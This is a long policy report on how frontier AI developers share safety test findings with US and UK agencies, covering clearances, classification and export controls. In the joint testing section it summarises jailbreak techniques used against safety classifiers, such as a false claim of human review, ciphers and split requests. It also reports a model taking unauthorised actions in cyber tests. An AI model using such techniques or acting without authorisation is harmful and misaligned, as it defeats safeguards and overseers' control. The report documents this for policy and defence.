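A company with foreign investors can still qualify for classified work. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no influence, a board resolution denying it access to classified information may be enough. If a foreign owner has real control, the company may have to put its classified work under a separate board of cleared Americans. Frontier developers are likely to be asked about their investors, because several have raised money abroad. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan, and Anthropic's include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar.

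Staff can read classified material only in approved rooms, and must leave their phones outside. Some intelligence requires a specially built room called a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. Classified computers need their own approval and cannot connect to the public internet. These rules are manageable for reading reports, but they make testing a frontier model expensive because the tests need many advanced chips inside the secure system. Most developers would do better to use a classified data centre that the government or a cloud company already runs.

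### Clearing people, or briefing them for a day

People can see classified information only if they pass a background check, sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work. Investigators look at matters such as debts, crimes, drug use and foreign contacts. In early 2025, a top secret clearance took about eight months on average. Secret clearances are usually faster, and some applicants get interim access while they wait. Waiting times change with the backlog, so a developer can ask its sponsor for a current estimate.

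An eight-month wait for a clearance is longer than the gap between many model releases. A developer that waits for an alarming result before it sponsors anyone will probably have no cleared staff when it needs them. It should start by sponsoring a few people from different teams, including a safety researcher, a security engineer and an executive who can delay a release. If it clears only lawyers and lobbyists, nobody who is allowed to see the technical evidence will be able to judge it.

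Officials can sometimes brief people much faster. In 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of bank executives and security staff and told them by secure video who was behind a long series of attacks on their websites. The Department of Homeland Security also has a programme for clearing people at critical infrastructure companies that have no classified contract. In an emergency involving an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland, an agency head can disclose classified information to people without clearance. The information remains classified, so they cannot repeat it.

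A short briefing works well for giving a warning but is much less useful for fixing a model, which may take weeks of experiments by people who need to check the details repeatedly.

### When only a few staff can read the results

Suppose the NSA finds that a model can carry out a rare kind of attack and tells the developer's two cleared employees. The engineers who train the model's safeguards have no clearance, so the two employees cannot tell them what to fix. Even an unexplained instruction to test a particular kind of software could reveal the secret.

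Before testing begins, the developer should ask for an unclassified version of each result. Under the executive order, officials should put a small amount of classified material in a separate annex where practicable, and mark which parts of a document are classified. The main report could then identify the behaviour for engineers to train away, and the annex could cover how the NSA knows it is dangerous.

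Ordinary clearances are also open only to US citizens. A non-citizen with rare skills can occasionally get limited access, but not to top secret material. Many leading researchers at American AI companies come from abroad, so the person who understands a model best may be ineligible. Google DeepMind has the same problem with much of its staff in London. A company may therefore end up choosing people for a safety decision by nationality, which could weaken the decision and cause resentment.

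The developer's staff may temporarily lose access to their own model. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes reports that models in the early-access review would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs, and that employees would have limited access. It is unclear whether this restricts only the use of the government's copy or also the company's own use. Restricting the company's own use would be much more disruptive, since the company might have to stop its own safety tests for up to 30 days. But it would also limit internal use of a powerful model before anyone outside has examined it.

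Cleared staff also face limits on what they can publish later, and some agreements require them to submit papers and talks for government review. A researcher who hears a classified idea and later has a similar one independently may struggle to prove where it came from. The developer should save dated records of its related research beforehand and keep some of its best researchers out of the briefing so that they can continue to publish freely.

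The developer also has limited control over where a classified result goes. One agency can usually pass it to another without asking the agency that produced it, unless that agency has marked the document as needing permission. The developer should ask for such a marking. It should also ask officials to set an early declassification date, such as the day a patch comes out. Otherwise the result may stay classified for ten years, by which time the model will be obsolete.

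### The dispute over the classified benchmark

The order that created the early-access framework calls for a classified way of measuring cyber ability. In August Constantin reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. By the end of October the government was claiming that the framework was at least partly classified too. In a letter quoted by Bot Mutiny, the government warned of "grave damage to national security", which does not exactly match the wording for any of the three classification levels in Executive Order 13526.

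Both accounts could be true if officials classified the framework after August. Because Protect Democracy had already requested the document, a senior official would have had to take part in the decision personally or direct it. The public evidence does not show whether that happened.

The government has a good argument for classifying the test questions, because a useful test of hacking ability may include attack methods that only the NSA knows.

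Critics object more to the secrecy around the questions. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details, leaving researchers and US allies to guess. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

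Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, told Nolan that a civilian agency should oversee AI so that people can see and question what it does. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous safety and security tests but argues that the government is now choosing, with no outside oversight, which products companies can release.

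Secrecy around a benchmark also tends to spread to related documents. Lauren Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and another 49 million that applied existing classifications to new documents. Each score sheet or email that draws on a classified test can become classified in the same way.

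The best compromise would be to classify the questions and the attack methods behind them but give every developer its own overall result in an unclassified letter. The early-access order already allows officials to share assessments with developers, so this would not need a new law. Clearer definitions would also help. A person familiar with the August briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the reported criteria for deciding which models the framework covers. If Congress made the review mandatory, a secret and vague threshold would be hard to reconcile with the clear standards that Mark and Scher think courts would demand.

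### Anthropic's nuclear safeguards

Anthropic's work with the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the best public example of classified testing that led to a practical safeguard. Starting in April 2024, NNSA specialists tested Claude models in a top secret environment to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not have run these tests well alone, because judging the answers takes knowledge that is secret by law.

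The NNSA then gave the company a list of topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is becoming dangerous. The list was controlled but not classified, so engineers without clearances could use it. They built a classifier, a separate program that checks conversations for signs of nuclear weapons work and is designed not to flag ordinary questions about reactors or medicine.

To protect users' privacy, the partners tested the classifier on invented questions. It flagged about 95% of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it was using the classifier on real conversations, and offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

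The test was small, and real conversations are less predictable than invented questions. Anthropic later saw some false alarms when people discussed news from the Middle East. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that if a model has never learned sensitive nuclear information, a reassuring result may show only that the information was missing, not that the testers searched thoroughly. Outsiders cannot settle this because the NNSA's detailed test results are not public.

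Even so, other developers could copy this division of labour, in which the NNSA kept the weapons knowledge and the detailed results, and Anthropic's engineers received only what they needed to build a defence. The same approach could work for biological weapons if an agency with the right expertise wrote the list.

### Controlled unclassified information

The NNSA's list is controlled unclassified information, which falls between classified and ordinary documents. This is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows the government to protect. According to *How Information Gets Classified* (Fenwick, 2026), it follows different rules from classified information and is not simply a lower level of secrecy. Its categories include companies' confidential business information, details of weaknesses in computer systems, and some unclassified nuclear information.

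People do not need a security clearance to see controlled unclassified information, but they do need a lawful government purpose, which can include working on a project with an agency. Non-citizens can often have access too, unless export controls or a special marking exclude them. Companies that handle this information for the government usually have to meet NIST security standards, but they can use ordinary offices and commercial computers that meet those standards.

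The protection is weaker than classification because labelling a document as controlled does not exempt it from US FOIA. Officials still need one of the law's exemptions to withhold it. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a proposal that would let the defence secretary withhold such information. If Congress passed it, the NSA's copies of developers' findings could become much harder to obtain, but CAISI's would not, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department.

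In the worked case, the developer should ask CAISI to handle Document A, the test scores, as controlled information and to report CAISI's own results at that level where possible. If the NSA must classify a finding, it can put it in an annex for the developer's cleared staff. Controlled handling also suits any details that officials need from Document B, the list of flaws, provided that the label does not delay a warning to the software makers. Document C, the training method, should stay at the company's offices, since a label on a government copy would not stop a spy from stealing it.

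## What the channels have produced so far

Developers and officials keep most shared findings private, so the public has little evidence about whether the sharing changes anything. The largest known result is the December 2026 warning about weaknesses in cryptography. For most other findings, outsiders have only what the companies and institutes chose to publish.

### The joint testing of 2025

The fullest accounts are posts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published on 12 September 2025 about their work with CAISI and UK AISI.

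OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects. One concerned ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the system, and the team later attacked the released version and found two new flaws. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

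CAISI's testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. This is probably the best public evidence that a channel works, because the product was already on the market and OpenAI had apparently missed the flaws in its own testing.

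In the other project, which began in May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute:

- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards;
- versions of its models with some safeguards removed;
- its internal rules on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations;
- tests with some protections switched off, including account bans.

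UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforces its rules or to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI did not disclose how long these changes took or whether every report led to a fix.

Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of the classifiers that protect its models from jailbreaks, before and after it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It described five kinds of weakness but did not say how many weaknesses were found in total or how long they took to fix. For example, testers could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text. They could also disguise harmful requests with ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that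 attack.

Both companies thought the exchange worked because the testers had deep access and stayed in regular contact. OpenAI staff met with UK AISI staff about once a week, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers at critical times. Anthropic also showed the testers its classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could refine an attack instead of guessing why it had failed. Anthropic found that public bug bounties brought in many varied reports, while specialist teams were better at finding subtle flaws.

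Deep access makes the results harder to interpret, since a real attacker would not have it. OpenAI acknowledged that outsiders would struggle to find some of the failures UK AISI found. It also reported the institute's view that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the testing, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would probably have triggered enough warnings to get banned.

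The two governments endorsed these accounts but added few details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts. The AI Security Institute also referred readers to those posts.

### How many evaluations the public has seen

NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. No later total appears to be public. NIST did not list the evaluations, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly what share led to a public report.

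At least two of these evaluations have been made public. CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes the o1 evaluation and links to a technical report. If no others have been published, fewer than 5% of the evaluations are public. CAISI has also published work on Chinese models, but that work may not be part of the total because the models' developers are not known to have testing agreements.

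The share of findings that is published has probably fallen since the June pause in CAISI's public reports. In November, ABC News reported that the centre was still not publishing its research. One exception is CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3, which UK AISI published. The two institutes found that the model trailed the leading closed US models in cyber ability.

A confidential channel can work well without publishing much, but the public loses useful information. In his June letter to the White House, which his office published, Senator Ted Budd pointed to CAISI's earlier reports of security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He argued that such reports help businesses avoid unsafe products.

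### Findings that led to changes in 2026

In the clearest case of its kind in 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6's safeguards because of private findings from UK AISI. OpenAI described the testing in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

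OpenAI therefore fixed specific vulnerabilities without removing the general weakness. The same problem had appeared in GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that UK AISI had found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test.

There is much less evidence that government findings change releases. According to Transformer, CAISI was peripheral to both the delay of GPT-5.6 and the withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it added a new classifier, which also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, CAISI's view of the old safeguards was probably not the reason for the withdrawal.

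Transformer also noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or its findings may be secret.

No public document appears to show that a confidential government finding changed a model's risk rating. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability in September, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents the rating as the company's own decision. According to the card, OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so a report about one model can help protect the next.

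Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests in a set of jailbreaks designed to defeat earlier models, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. But other AI models wrote those jailbreaks, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to its training. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the government's findings contributed.

Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that UK AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. In response, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. In a later simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, although Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour.

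It is unclear whether this incident was related to Anthropic's decision not to give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute may still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

### The audit of the 2023 commitments

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published an audit of the 16 companies that had signed the White House's voluntary commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in material the companies published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

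| Question about information sharing | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Does it belong to a forum or similar arrangement for sharing? | 16 of 16 |
| Does it share information with other companies? | 9 of 16 |
| Does that forum share information about risks? | 7 of 16 |
| Does it share information with governments? | 2 of 16 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with governments, because their 2024 memoranda let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models directly. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the institute, but the researchers found no evidence that members gave it non-public information. The researchers also gave no credit for selling AI to the government, testifying to Congress or answering investigators.

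A company that shared findings confidentially and published nothing about it scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that companies might be keeping their commitments without documenting it, and that some might not be allowed to disclose what they had told a government. They still thought it fair to judge public commitments by public evidence, and recommended that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment.

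The score of 2 out of 16 is therefore a minimum. A company can also earn the point just by having an agreement, even if it never reports a dangerous finding. Google and Microsoft would probably earn the point today because of their agreements with CAISI, which would raise the score to 4 out of 16.

### Why the evidence is hard to interpret

Developers and agencies choose what to disclose, and they have little reason to publicise a report that a developer ignored or an agency lost. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about successful projects that they hoped others would copy. There may be failures that neither side has mentioned.

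The record looks weaker for findings that evaluators publish themselves. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and other evaluators. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of a wider group of 211 findings, but only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

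Companies may have fixed some of the flaws described in the other 86% of warnings without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. It is also unclear whether developers act on confidential findings more often. Confidentiality gives them time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but it also reduces public pressure to act.

System cards fill few of these gaps. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that the developers did 68% of them internally. The cards also differ widely in how they describe outside testing and often leave out the methods, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

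Even a complete record would not show what would have happened without the channel, because other testers might have found the same flaws a week later. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in 2025, and four private firms tested GPT-5.6 alongside UK AISI. Mythos 5.1 offers a rough comparison because it did not go through UK AISI's tests, but it differs from earlier models in too many other ways to isolate the channel's effect.

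In a fairer test, a developer would give the same model to two teams, one of them from government, and keep their findings separate until both had finished. The flaws that only the government team found would be a reasonable measure of what the channel adds.

### Signs that a channel is working

An outsider can still judge a channel by signs that reveal no dangerous details.

| Sign | A good result | What is public now |
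|---|---|---|
| Time from report to fix | Days for a simple flaw | One clear case: one business day for ChatGPT Agent |
| Share of findings fixed | Nearly all serious findings, before release | No percentages for government findings |
| Retesting | The evaluator confirms that the fix works | A few favourable opinions, mostly reported by the companies |
| Effort needed to find the next jailbreak | Rises with each model | Some results from UK AISI |
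| Testing time before release | Enough for several rounds | Companies describe the access but seldom give UK AISI's or CAISI's dates |
| Evaluations completed and published | Regular totals for both | CAISI's total from May 2026 |
| Releases or ratings changed | A yearly total, with reasons where possible | No totals |
| Refusals and leaks | Few, and disclosed promptly | Press reports of refusals, but no official totals |

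Repair time is easy to measure, but using it alone would reward quick patches over deeper changes such as Anthropic's redesign. It should be reported alongside the results of retesting.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak is closer to what the public cares about. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that UK AISI's searches for universal jailbreaks were taking longer, although every system AISI tested still had weaknesses. Search times are comparable across years only if the testers have similar skills and access, and better AI tools could shorten a search even if the safeguards were no weaker.

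CAISI and UK AISI could each publish a yearly count of the serious findings they reported, the median time to a fix and the number still open after 90 days, without exposing any flaw or company. Developers could check these figures against their own records and object to any errors.

In the worked case, the developer should record when it sent the test scores (Document A), when officials replied, and what it changed as a result. For the list of unpatched flaws (Document B), it should record when each software maker received the report and when the patch came out. It can publish those dates once most users have installed the patches.

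## What can go wrong when a government holds the findings

The exchanges that improved developers' safeguards also left copies of sensitive material in government files. Spies may steal those copies, agencies may use them to attack other countries' systems, and officials may use them against the developer. There are well-documented cases of theft and offensive use from before frontier AI. Most of the evidence about officials acting against a developer comes from 2026 and is harder to interpret.

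### Theft from government systems

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including details of their debts and foreign contacts, and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. US officials blamed China. The hackers had used a contractor's login details and stayed in the network for almost a year. The agency's inspector general had warned about its security for years. AI developers' employees fill in the same kind of form when they apply for security clearances, and stolen forms could help a spy put pressure on people who know a training method.

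A smaller breach in January 2024 is closer to the risk developers face. Hackers entered a CISA system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own weak points, which the law had required them to submit. The hackers got in through a flaw in remote-access software, days after CISA had told other agencies to guard against it. CISA found no sign that the hackers had copied anything, but warned the companies that the hackers might have seen the files. In December 2024 the Treasury, which now houses Gold Eagle, disclosed that Chinese state hackers had reached unclassified documents on its staff's computers.

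Sharing findings with a government adds a second copy that could be stolen, because the company keeps its own. This risk exists even though AI companies are also targets and the NSA probably guards secrets better than most of them do.

A developer can limit the number of copies it shares and trace leaks by giving each agency a slightly different version of a document. It should also require agencies to notify it promptly of any breach. Federal law requires agencies to tell Congress about a major security incident within seven days, but they have no general duty to tell a company whose documents the hackers may have read.

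### Use for attack instead of defence

An unpatched flaw is useful to an intelligence agency only until the software's maker fixes it. The US government decides whether to disclose such flaws or keep them through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to a charter that the White House published in 2017, it works like this:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
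2. The secretariat tells the other members within one business day, and they have five more to object.
3. If specialists from the agencies cannot agree, a board decides, by vote if necessary. It includes the intelligence agencies and civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

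The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and what intelligence it could bring in.

An AI developer has no seat on the board and may never learn what it decides. The charter also exempts flaws that the government received under an agreement restricting their disclosure, so a badly drafted nondisclosure agreement could keep a flaw out of the normal review. This is another reason for the agreement to let either side warn the software maker. Flaws that researchers report for rapid disclosure also skip the review, but the government does not have to decide whether to disclose those.

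The process covers flaws, not AI models or training methods. No public procedure governs whether the NSA may use a jailbreak or a training method in its own operations.

The public knows little about the results. In its first unclassified report, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had gone through the process in earlier years. It did not say how many it kept.

The best evidence of what can go wrong is EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years. After the agency learned that the tool had been stolen, it told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted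 hospitals across England. The United States blamed North Korea for the attack. How the Shadow Brokers got the tool is still not publicly known.

Defenders of the process reply that a patch existed two months before WannaCry, and that intelligence from secret flaws can save lives. They also argue that rivals seldom find the same flaw, and in 2017 researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that outsiders discovered only about 6% of a collection of secret flaws each year. That argument is much weaker now that different AI models often find the same flaws, so an agency that keeps a flaw secret should expect an adversary to have it soon.

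NIST, which houses CAISI, has also learned that taking advice from an agency with offensive cyber interests can be risky. In 2006 it approved a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had helped to write. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into the method, and NIST withdrew it. CAISI now depends on the NSA for much of its classified cyber expertise.

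### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards and told the company.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

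The next afternoon officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department followed with a letter at 5:21 p.m. that required government approval before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use the models. The company could not check its users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

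The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist, read the report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Neither source is fully independent, because Anthropic ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report, but officials have published no technical evidence to contradict them.

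The department let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

A shared finding helped to trigger the order, but it came from Amazon and went straight to political leaders. There is no public evidence that officials used anything Anthropic had given CAISI. Other information from Anthropic may still have counted against the company. It had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier version of Mythos, and officials approved the list. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. This damaged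 trust, and the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls a few weeks earlier over a foreign user of Mythos (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that user without needing a threat. The episode suggests that sharing a customer list with a government can be as risky as sharing test scores.

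Nobody outside government yet knows whether officials had evidence beyond Amazon's report, or how much the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic influenced them. A White House official called the quarrel completely unrelated. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the controls as proof that he had been right to ban the company.

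Telling officials in advance did not protect Anthropic. The company had notified them of the release several times without hearing an objection, and it says they explicitly approved the release. Afterwards it promised the government more information, including earlier access to models and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Pressure can therefore lead a company to share more, at least if it needs permission to sell its products.

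The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Rozenshtein found it plausible, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted foreigners from every country while citing a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries. It also argues that answering a user's question may not "release" the technology behind a model, since the user never sees the weights or code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. Such cases are hard to win because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review.

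### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The dispute began over a contract. Anthropic let the Defense Department use Claude for many kinds of intelligence and cyber work, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused, and in late February and early March the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That label is normally used for dangers such as sabotage or spying by a supplier.

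Two courts have reached different results, partly because the department relied on two statutes.

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by 2 to 1 |
| Meaning of supply-chain risk | Anthropic did not meet the narrower definition | A broader 2018 law covers a supplier that can manipulate a product, whatever its motive |
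| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | The company should have had a hearing first | The need for speed justified a hearing afterwards |

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the California court found that the government's whole explanation came from a four-page memo. The government had also dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could access its models after the department installed them. Before the dispute, the department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it a top secret facility clearance.

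The appeals court saw the technical risk differently. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department would need those new versions. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reasoning could apply to any frontier developer, since they all train safeguards into their models.

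On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it.

The public record does not suggest that a confidential test result led to the designation. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had explained in emails to the department why Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The government put the emails in its official record of the decision, and the California court quoted them in its public order. What a developer says about its model's weaknesses during a contract negotiation may therefore become evidence.

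### Federal consumer-protection inquiries

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices.

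It is unclear whether anything the companies had shared with CAISI or the NSA prompted the inquiries. Several safety incidents were already public by then, so the FTC did not need a confidential tip. It can also demand documents directly, so withholding a finding from CAISI would not stop the FTC from getting it. But the FTC's chairman sits on the White House AI task force, so a developer should ask whether task force members can see its voluntary reports.

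A developer can reduce this risk by making its public safety claims match what it tells the government in private. A confidential report that a safeguard often fails would be damaging evidence if the developer were advertising the safeguard as reliable. Material the FTC obtains by subpoena in such an investigation is exempt from US FOIA, but the FTC can still use it in a lawsuit.

### When only the executive knows

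If only the executive branch knows what the strongest models can do, it may be able to use them to favour particular companies. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the early-access order allows this through its loose terms for trusted partners. Large developers might accept such a system because it would keep out smaller rivals. The brief limited release of GPT-5.6 is less alarming, but outsiders could find it hard to detect a decision to restrict a model to that limited group permanently.

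The government may also want the abilities for itself. In February Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions. Even after banning the company, the government discussed working with it on Mythos. Amodei had argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If only intelligence agencies knew about such an ability, the public could not debate whether the law should change. The Center for American Progress adds that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users before allowing its release, though it cites no case of this.

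Secrecy also weakens outside review. Congress cannot easily question a decision it has not heard about, and Protect Democracy has had to sue to get even the rules of the early-access framework. Courts tend to defer to the government on national security. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, contrasting the financial harm to one company with the military's need for AI during a war. Outside scientists could examine the June jailbreak only because Anthropic showed Moussouris the report.

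Those who would leave the findings with national security agencies have strong arguments too. The NSA knows which attacks would work against real networks and what foreign hackers can already do. Sharing the findings with more people makes a leak more likely. In an emergency, officials may need to act within hours, before a committee or court could meet. One official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration until the government had strengthened its own defences.

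Some also argue that elected leaders, not companies, should decide matters of war and security. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, since it says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process.

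The case for having the agencies do the testing is convincing for cyber and nuclear abilities, but much weaker for biology, where no agency has a comparable role. It also does not justify letting the agencies' political superiors act without review. The June order depended on a claim about a jailbreak that outside experts could assess within days without classified information. The institute CEPA asked who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what quality of evidence and by what process. The secret letter to Anthropic contained no answers to those questions.

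### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy deals with every risk, and several depend on Congress.

| Remedy | Misuse it addresses | Main weakness | Who can create it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Punishing the developer, or using its finding to attack | The developer may never learn of a breach | Developer and agency by contract; Congress by law |
| Separate testers | Pressure on testers from enforcers or offensive units | Testers lose access to some experts | The president or Congress |
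| Inspectors general | Hidden breaches of the rules | They usually arrive after the harm | Already exist at most agencies |
| Reports to Congress | Secret decisions | Members may be unable to discuss what they learn | Congress |
| Delayed publication | Permanent secrecy | Some methods stay dangerous for years | Developer and agency |
| Parallel sharing | One agency suppressing or distorting a finding | Every extra copy can leak | Developer |

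Limits on how a government may use findings are strongest in a statute, such as the bars on regulatory use in the 2015 Act, but Congress can remove them in a crisis. During the Second World War, Congress suspended the legal protection that kept census answers confidential. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found that the Census Bureau then gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington. Limits on use therefore work best alongside a rule that officials delete what they no longer need.

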